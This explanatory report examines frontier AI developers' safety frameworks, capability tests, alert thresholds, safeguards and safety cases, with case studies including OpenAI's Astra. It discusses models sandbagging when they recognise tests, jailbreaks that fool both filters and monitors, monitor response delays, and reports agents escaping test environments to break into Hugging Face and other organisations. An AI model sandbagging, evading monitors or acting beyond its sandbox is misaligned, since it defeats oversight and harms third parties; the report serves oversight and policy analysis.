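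Refusals can also lower a score. A model that refuses nine dangerous questions in ten could score 10 per cent even if it knows every answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis published by the safety research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards, because safeguards can fail and people can bypass them. The earlier tests measure what the model can do, and the later ones measure what users can get from it. SecureBio checked for refusals and observed none from the OpenAI model.

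Outside testers can partly check a developer's methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations of frontier models that the institute has run since November 2023. A body that tests several companies' models may notice when its own tests draw more ability out of a model than the developer's tests did.

It is harder to rely on tests if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Testers sometimes look for signs of recognition in what a model writes, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that open remarks about being tested should be most common in models capable enough to notice a test but not capable enough to keep quiet about it. If the next model makes fewer of these remarks, it may be recognising fewer tests or just mentioning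 them less.

He also suggests comparing a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones, since the two usually rise together. If each earlier model's scores on ordinary and dangerous molecular biology were within five points of each other, and a new model scores 90 per cent on the first and 40 per cent on the second, testers should find out why. The gap would not prove deception, because the model might have refused some questions or been trained on data with the hazardous material removed. The comparison would also miss a model that held back on both sets of questions.

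### Laboratory tasks and real attacks

Even a perfectly measured score shows only how well a model performs the test's task, which may differ from what an attack requires. The Future of Life Institute lists ten kinds of biological test for Claude Opus 4, including written virology tasks, knowledge questions, short problems in computational biology, and attempts to design DNA that would evade a supplier's safety screening. None required a novice to grow, purify or store anything. The laboratory trial that Anthropic later supported came closer to a real attack.

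Tests differ from real attacks in ways that can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A simulated company network may have no security staff watching it, so a model that succeeds there could fail against a defended target. But the simulation usually has one target, while a criminal can try thousands and abandon the difficult ones. A 1 per cent success rate looks harmless in a test of one network, but it would mean about ten successful attacks against 1,000 similar networks.

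Testers may also examine the wrong combination of tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may create abilities that testers would miss by evaluating either one alone. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. A chatbot might explain how to choose among protein designs but be unable to produce them, while a design program might produce thousands that a novice couldn't interpret. An agent that can operate the program could do both. Since other companies may release such software after the model, an adequate test may become inadequate within months.

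### Twenty failures in a row

A single clear success, such as breaking into a realistic network under fair conditions, can show that a model has an ability. To rule the ability out, testers have to draw a conclusion about every attempt other people might make, often with more time and better tools than the testers had.

This difference affected decisions even before companies began using safeguards as a precaution. In 2024, OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It also reported that the model was significantly more useful than Google search to trained experts planning an attack. Those results did not clearly rule out useful help for novices.

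The statistics of rare successes make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at a task and fails all of them. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, testers usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 14 per cent. With more attempts, if all fail, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

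| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A success rate of 14 per cent could be very dangerous, because someone who made ten attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate was below 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 attempts without a success. For a cyber task, that mostly means paying for more computing power, but a laboratory trial could require recruiting 300 novices and supervising each for weeks.

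The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the 20 attempts consist of five tries at each of four tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, the testers have only four separate observations, and the upper limit rises from 14 to 53 per cent. A fault in the setup, such as a broken tool that the model needs every time, could cause 300 failures without providing any evidence about the model's ability.

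A developer can still rule out a threshold when a model fails much easier tasks that any dangerous model would have to complete. Anthropic used this method for automated AI research. In version 2.2 of its policy, it said it could rule out both of its thresholds in this area if a model had not reached an earlier checkpoint, completing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Such tasks are much cheaper to run than a month of simulated research. Once a model passes the checkpoint, the developer needs the harder test.

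### How low to set an alert threshold

An alert threshold has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long it takes to install safeguards.

Take a capability measure that doubles every four months. The company tests every three months, and safeguards take two more to install. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold on one test. Staff do not discover that it has crossed until the next test, three months later, and the safeguards are ready two months after that. In those five months, the capability grows by a factor of

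2^(5/4) = 2.38

To have safeguards ready in time, the company must set the alert threshold at 1 ÷ 2.38, or about 42 per cent of the dangerous level. The space between 42 and 100 per cent is the safety buffer. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Longest delay before safeguards are ready | Alert threshold as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 months | 42% |
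| Tests every month | 3 months | 59% |
| Tests every six months | 8 months | 25% |
| Safeguards take a year to install | 15 months | 7% |
| Capability doubles every two months | 5 months | 18% |

More frequent testing helps, but not much if the safeguards are slow to build. If they take a year, even monthly tests would require an alert threshold at about 11 per cent of the dangerous level. Many harmless models would cross a threshold that low. It would be better to start building the safeguards without waiting for an alert. Anthropic did this before it first used its ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but the company began preparing them because it expected that a later model might.

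The buffer must also allow for weak elicitation. If tests draw out only 80 per cent of a model's ability, the alert threshold in the original example falls from 42 to 34 per cent. The calculation assumes smooth growth, so it can fail if capability jumps. If a new generation is three times as capable as the last, capability could rise from 40 to 120 per cent of the dangerous level with no test in between. The company would then have to test versions of the model during training, or forecast the result before training starts.

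These percentages only make sense on a scale where doubling the number means doubling the ability. Scores on a set of questions are not on such a scale, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent and the last few questions may be much harder than the first. If a dangerous model would answer 90 per cent correctly, an alert set at 38 per cent (42 per cent of 90) would not necessarily give five months' warning.

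The length of task a model can complete is a more suitable scale. Suppose fully automating a researcher's job requires tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and the length that models can manage doubles every four months. That length would need to grow twentyfold from Anthropic's eight-hour mark, which would take a little over 17 months. That would be ample time for most preparations if the trend continued and the longer tasks required no new kind of skill.

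Low alert thresholds also cause false alarms. If a harmless model takes ten independent tests and has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the alert threshold on each by luck, the chance of at least one alert is 40 per cent. A false alarm does little harm if the response is a closer look, but it does far more if it automatically delays a release, and staff may then start to distrust the tests.

### How often developers test

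The Future of Life Institute compared the testing rules that companies had published by late 2025. Few gave an interval that could be used in the calculation above.

| Developer | When it tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in further training and elicitation |
| OpenAI | Before deployment of each model its framework covers |
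| Google DeepMind | Regularly, with changes in frequency as progress speeds up |
| Meta | During development, and again when a model is close to finishing training or has finished |
| xAI | Continuously, using public benchmarks and monitoring of live use |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | No published framework |

Only Anthropic's rule set numerical limits on the gap between tests: a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months, whichever came first. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If it grew ninefold a year, as in an example Anthropic later gave for its AI research threshold, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually apply first. A capability that doubled every four months could grow 2.8-fold in that time. Anthropic measured the six months by the calendar because it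 had no way to measure gains from elicitation directly.

Testing before each release keeps untested models from reaching customers, but if staff use a model for five months before its release, such testing provides no warning during that time. Google DeepMind's approach can respond to faster progress, although outsiders cannot tell from the word "regularly" whether a test is overdue. On paper, xAI tests most often, but repeating a saturated benchmark adds very little information.

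In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the Critical Capability Level itself. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic became the first of the three companies to apply a higher level of safeguards because it could not rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required it to apply these safeguards unless it could show that the model did not need them.

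The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial in Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as high. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, scored 42 per cent.

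Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, it could rule out only the need for ASL-4, so it applied ASL-3. It called this decision "precautionary and provisional" and had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The trial was better evidence than a knowledge test because it measured what people achieved with the model, but it measured only written plans. Anthropic published little about why it chose its cutoff or how well it had trained participants to use the models, so outsiders could not tell whether 42 per cent was safely below the dangerous level or only slightly below it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked more broadly whether such tests provide good evidence about a model's ability to help amateurs develop bioweapons.

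### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and complete tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical risk, the first time the company had used that designation. Its definition of High requires that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

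OpenAI had explained its reasoning a month earlier in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which argued that it would be unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards. The company expected its coming models to reach the High threshold, so it had already started to prepare. For the release of ChatGPT agent, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its use with classifiers and other tools, and enforced its rules against users who broke them.

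OpenAI had weaker evidence for this decision than Anthropic had for its own, if the designation is read as a finding about the model. It had tests of relevant knowledge and troubleshooting, and a trend towards the High level, but no demonstration of a novice succeeding. The evidence was stronger as a reason for precaution, since results from earlier chatbots may have understated what an agent could do when it can search for information, compare sources and keep working on a problem. The following month, OpenAI also released GPT-5 with safeguards for the High level in biology.

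### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for biological and cyber risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two risks separately. For biology, Google used threat models, tests for the CCL and the lower Tracked Capability Level, other fixed question sets, and outside testing. It also examined whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. For cyber, Google assessed the CCL with its own and outside evaluators' tests, and described how it tried to draw out the model's full ability.

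Google responded with safeguards in both areas and tested how well they covered dangerous requests and withstood jailbreaks. It also monitored accounts after launch and ran a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

The finding matters because Google had earlier warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold more than a year before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached it by February 2026. Google revised its levels in the meantime, so the interval is not an exact measure of the buffer, but Google still had much longer to prepare than the five months in the worked example.

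In the same report, Google reached a firmer conclusion about AI research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work. Google could look for acceleration that had already happened in its own research, but it has no comparable record of novices trying to build weapons with Gemini.

### Prudence and information

The case for acting on "cannot rule out" is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause expected harm of $2.5 billion. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth installing once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

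$100 million ÷ $2.5 billion = 4 per cent

A company that waited for proof that a threshold had been crossed would leave people exposed to the risk while it ran more tests. Anthropic has given a similar reason for its decision on Claude Opus 4.

The same reasoning is less convincing when the response is expensive. If halting development would cost the company $2 billion, the chance of danger would have to exceed 80 per cent to justify the halt, with the other figures unchanged. A much larger possible harm would lower that percentage. But a rule that treats every unresolved doubt as a crossed threshold can require a halt when the evidence justifies only a filter. OpenAI faced the more demanding case in August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

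Critics object that readers learn very little from the phrase. In a discussion under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Both models get the same safeguards, but the company claims to know that the threshold has been crossed only in the first case. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether the danger is real enough to justify a law or a restriction on a competitor.

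A developer might rule out a danger only when the chance that a model is above the threshold is below 2 per cent. It would then say that it could not rule out the danger whether that chance was 5, 40 or 95 per cent. The public would therefore get no warning from this wording as the developer's models moved from 5 to 95 per cent. Poor tests could also lead the developer to say this, since a company that ran no tests could not rule anything out either.

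The three decisions show that "cannot rule out" can still be somewhat informative. In May 2025, Anthropic used the phrase for only one of two models that it had tested in the same way and released on the same day. Google used it for biological and cyber risk in Argon but reached a definite finding on AI research. Both developers had tests that could have led them to a different conclusion. Once every new model passes those tests, the results can no longer change the conclusion, and the phrase describes the tests rather than the model.

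Developers could make the phrase more useful by publishing their estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the result that would have ruled this out, and how many attempts the model had. A reporting standard called STREAM already covers some of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about their chemical and biological tests of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model report that follows such a standard lets readers distinguish a developer that tested thoroughly and remained unsure from one that barely tested.

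## Whether the response can be specified before it is needed

When a developer can't rule out that a model is dangerous, it has to apply a response it may have promised years earlier. By then, attackers may have learned to get around the safeguards it named, or engineers may have built better ones. How much this matters depends on whether the developer promised particular measures, a result or a convincing argument.

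### Measures, outcomes and arguments

If a model could help novices make a pathogen, its developer could promise to filter every answer and to let nobody copy the weights without a colleague's approval. It could promise to keep the weights safe from criminal groups, without specifying how. Or it could promise to hold the model back until it has made a convincing case that releasing it won't make a biological attack significantly more likely.

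Anthropic's ASL-2 standard, which covered all its models until the company first applied ASL-3, is mostly a list of measures. They include publishing model cards, training models to be harmless, paying people who report jailbreaks and reviewing suppliers' security. Outsiders can check some of these without the company's help, for example by looking for a model card online.

Attackers make a list of safeguards obsolete by adapting to it. A developer that promised to run a filter is still keeping its promise if the filter catches dangerous questions in plain English but misses the same questions in a simple code. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily satisfy them while destroying their value.

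A promised outcome lasts longer, because the company has to replace the filter once it stops working. But outsiders can rarely observe the outcome. If nobody has stolen a company's weights, its security may be excellent, or no capable thief may have tried. Outsiders need audits or the results of simulated attacks to tell the difference. The same promise can also become more expensive to meet, since criminal groups are harder to keep out once they have capable AI models.

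If the company promises a safety argument, outsiders can examine whatever reasoning and evidence it publishes. They can't show that the company failed a test, because it never agreed to one. The argument also holds only while its premises remain true. A new jailbreak or an upgrade that makes the model more capable can suddenly undermine it.

### How Anthropic built ASL-3

Anthropic defined ASL-3 mainly by outcomes. Deployment safeguards had to be robust to persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and security safeguards had to strongly protect the model weights against theft by non-state attackers.

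The deployment standard also required Anthropic to map the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and to build several layers of defence. Red-teamers then had to demonstrate that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic also had to find and fix successful attacks quickly, and choose in advance the evidence that would show whether its safeguards were working.

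The word "consistently" makes this standard achievable. Suppose a novice needs 30 correct answers to make a weapon, and each attempt to get one past the filters works 10 per cent of the time. The novice will need about 300 attempts, of which about 270 will fail. If each failure carries a 2 per cent chance that monitors notice and ban the account, the chance of getting through all of them is

0.98²⁷⁰ = 0.4 per cent

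A filter that lets through one request in ten can therefore still stop nearly everyone, provided that banned users can't open new accounts. This no longer holds if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any question, because that person would fail too rarely for the monitors to notice.

The security standard covered criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, among others, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the policy also removed sophisticated insiders from the scope, eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard. A company can weaken a promised outcome by shortening the list of attackers it covers, just as it can weaken a list of measures by removing one.

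Anthropic believed these safeguards were achievable with "sufficient investment and advance planning". It estimated that security would need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, and later judged the cost reasonable. Because it was writing the standard for the next generation of models, it could also make a fair guess at what those models would do and who would want to misuse them.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the safeguards it had already built as a minimum standard, promising classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it developed for ASL-3. An auditor could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new versions. But attackers improve, so classifiers only as robust as the first ones will protect less over time. Anthropic expects to go further and keep misuse by individuals and small teams unlikely, but says it can't guarantee this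 against "continually adaptive attackers".

### ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it applied ASL-3 in May 2025, it still planned to describe ASL-4 "in a future update". It had said only that ASL-4 security would protect the weights from theft by "state-level adversaries", and had not described the deployment standard.

By then Anthropic had set itself a looser deadline. Version 2.2 required it to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. Since Anthropic decided when a model reached a threshold, it also controlled when the description was due. It never found that a model required ASL-4, and before the description was due, version 3.0 replaced the levels with arguments.

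An undefined response undermines the agreement that makes if-then commitments attractive, because people sceptical of the risk can't estimate how burdensome the response would be, and people worried about the risk can't judge whether it would be enough. Someone who expected ASL-4 to mean stronger security and someone who expected it to mean a long halt could both have supported it, and would have discovered their disagreement only when a model reached that level.

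A detailed list of ASL-4 measures written in 2023 would probably have become outdated, because developers have since moved from chatbots to agents that work for hours on their own. At least for security, Anthropic could still have published a provisional outcome for the measures to achieve and revised it later. RAND offered suitable definitions in 2024.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, with rough figures for what those attackers could put into one operation.

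| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
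| SL5 | The same hackers, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Anthropic's phrase "state-level adversaries" could have meant either SL4 or SL5, because the attackers at both levels work for states, though those at SL5 have a hundred times as much money. A company with SL4 security could therefore have claimed to meet the standard, while a critic who read the phrase as SL5 could have said the company fell far short.

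Karnofsky argues that SL5 is not currently possible, which is also RAND's view. This is a good reason not to promise SL5 by a fixed date, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped treating SL4 as something it might have to reach alone. Anthropic justifies that change with its argument about competitors.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

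1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

If one of five companies spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the total falls only to 60 per cent, but if all five do so, it falls to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic recommends security near SL4 to the whole industry instead of promising it alone. Anthropic has also committed to following its own recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

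The argument is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the rest, because securing its own weights would remove much more of the danger.

For models that could accelerate research, Anthropic also sets a standard that SL4 wouldn't meet. It recommends that a developer show that stealing the weights wouldn't make even teams backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would likely take security roughly in line with SL4. But a state might well make it a top priority to steal a model that doubles the pace of AI research, and RAND would then call for SL5.

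Anthropic partly closes this gap by not requiring a developer to defend against states that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime. If the strongest states joined one, SL4 might be enough to stop everyone else. Without such a regime, the developer would have to make a strong argument, which existing security may not support.

### Stopping until someone writes the safeguards

OpenAI must stop development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it doesn't have to predict the right ones years ahead, and it can't continue just because it doesn't know them. Anthropic's ASL-4 safeguards were also unspecified, but Anthropic could remove ASL-4 without having stopped anything.

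The rule does not define the Critical standard. OpenAI would write the standard during a halt that was costing the company money, then judge whether its own safeguards met it. Read literally, the rule ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them. A separate rule addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

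Whether the rule discourages a company from declaring a model Critical depends largely on how much work the company has already done on the standard. Suppose a halt costs $200 million a month and writing the standard from scratch takes ten months. Declaring a model Critical would then cost $2 billion, or $400 million if staff had already done eight months of the work. A company that expects to keep its promise therefore has a strong reason to prepare early. If a company hasn't prepared, the expense gives it a strong motive to doubt its test results.

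OpenAI was still rewriting its framework when it disclosed in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. This is evidence against the fear that a burdensome response will always deter a developer from disclosing a risk. However, OpenAI may have had less choice than usual, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already drawn attention to its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discusses Astra alongside the break-in.

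The episode also showed that a complete halt can hinder the work needed to lift it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller training runs to validate its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Researchers may need some training to learn which safeguards work, but the word "halt" doesn't define how much is allowed. A better rule would specify which experiments may continue, on what scale, and who must approve lifting the halt.

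When safeguards are missing, the fallback is a halt, and the company bears the cost of the delay. This fallback would be more reliable if someone who doesn't bear that cost decided when the halt starts and ends.

### What it takes to "sufficiently minimize" a risk

OpenAI has to decide whether its safeguards for a High or Critical model are good enough. Staff first identify how severe harm could happen and choose safeguards against each possibility. For every safeguard, they decide how to measure its effectiveness and what result it must achieve. They collect this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk and any important limitations.

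The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders then decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Outsiders stress-test the safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. The group also tries to make its recommendations for further action as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so it weighs disruption as well as safety.

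OpenAI's examples of arguments that safeguards are adequate include pointing to refusals that resist jailbreaks and to monitors that catch people who get past the refusals. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a pathogen. Refusals stop 98 per cent of them, leaving 20, and monitors catch 90 per cent of those, leaving two. But a jailbreak that gets past the refusals may also get past the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the 20, ten people get help, even though each safeguard may have passed its own test.

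OpenAI does not state how many would be too many. Two members of the group could accept every measurement and still disagree about the release, because one thinks two people a year is sufficiently few and the other doesn't. Anthropic's recommendations have the same weakness, since they depend on whether people become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. These phrases don't go out of date, but only because they don't specify an amount of risk.

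### Whether a safety case would do better

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In the pathogen example, the main claim might be that no more than five people a year will get dangerous help. Narrower claims about refusals, monitoring and theft would support it, each with its own evidence. A reader who learned that the same trick fools both the model and the monitor could see at once which claim had failed, and that ten people would now get dangerous help.

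*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make that a system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Inability is usually the easiest to show, and METR's reviewers mainly relied on it in October, but this argument fails as models improve.

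Advisers' verdicts are the least comfortable basis because people would have to trust one AI system's judgement of another. In version 3.0, Anthropic warns of the related problem that models may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate its evidence. A safety case would need to show that no such manipulation had happened.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. A regulator would still need to decide how much risk to accept. If a company's safety case uses "acceptably safe" without defining it, the term is as vague as "sufficiently minimize". Feakins and colleagues find that existing safety cases for alignment have significant limitations compared with established practice in other industries.

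On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

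In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 reports that a case under the guidelines should cover how training avoids teaching the model bad behaviour, how its sandbox contains it, and how monitors would catch it misbehaving. Staff should look for flawed training tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of every agent's actions.

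Some of the guidelines would work without anyone making a judgement at the time. For example, if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. Because the arguments in a case can go out of date, OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

Before a run can start or continue, another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If each had a 30 per cent chance of approving a bad case and judged independently, all three would approve it only 2.7 per cent of the time. In practice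 the protection is weaker, because the leaders read the same documents and work for the same company.

The guidelines clearly improve on "sufficiently minimize" by explaining how people should challenge a case. As described, they set no level of risk at which a reviewer must refuse. They also cover training, so they don't replace the Safety Advisory Group's judgement before a release. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

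Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and called for AI labs to be run like nuclear plants. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse it a licence. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, but leave the vetoes to OpenAI's own executives. An auditor who found a false premise would have to persuade the company to stop the run.

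## Whether companies act as their thresholds require

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it wanted to sell, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold calls for a halt to development, which is OpenAI's most demanding promise. OpenAI did slow down, but another of its models had just caused a serious security incident, so the threshold explains only some of the pauses that followed.

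### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra was not involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

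The incident exposed a weakness in tying safeguards to release. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them in the research environment. OpenAI's safeguards for a High cyber model are due before release or large-scale internal use, and a capability evaluation may count as neither, even though testers deliberately use a version of the model that rarely refuses. An evaluation can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to assess. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, when it reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

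OpenAI immediately paused any work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

### From the first warning to release

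On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI said it was tightening network access and the protection of model weights, and pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

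By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements and was continuing. A "significant number" of workloads remained paused, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was far from running normally again.

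OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring required compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models used for inference (producing output). If 1,000 chips were running monitored models, the monitors would need about 200 more. The Next Web overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine, because the percentage doesn't apply to computing that OpenAI leaves unmonitored.

Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for an agent that can attack computers.

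OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

Most users got a version with restricted cyber abilities. OpenAI first gave access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group that included the US government and companies in its trusted-access programme. It declined to tell Fortune (2026) which companies these were. It planned to admit more defenders later through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

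### The evidence for the finding

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not rely on this score because Astra might have seen the answers in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

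These two discoveries are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the scores are, because that threshold concerns zero-day exploits. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the user's computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

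This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, although it doesn't fully match the definition. One way to reach Critical is to produce exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI described successes against a browser, its engine and an operating system, which a sceptical assessor might not count as many. It also wrote that Astra works without a person "guiding each step", which would allow more human help than the definition does. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, even though it had a commercial reason to cite these doubts and rate it High.

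OpenAI said it was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the engine's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws are real. Their confirmation would be a more independent check than a benchmark score OpenAI calculated itself.

### What stopped, and why

The pauses had different causes and covered different work.

| Work | What happened | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Paused at once, then resumed after review | Hugging Face incident |
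| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Paused for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Astra activities below the stricter security standard | Paused from 7 August, with many still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical capability |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held until 28 August | Both developments, and the need for a safer training environment |
| Smaller Astra training and evaluation that met the standard | Continued | Needed to study the model and test safeguards |
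| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Temporary restraint, with no separate cause given |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to the model that escaped. An August article in Fortune (2026) also cited the Preparedness Framework, which it read as committing OpenAI to pause development at Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But two weeks later it wrote that the two-week training pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure.

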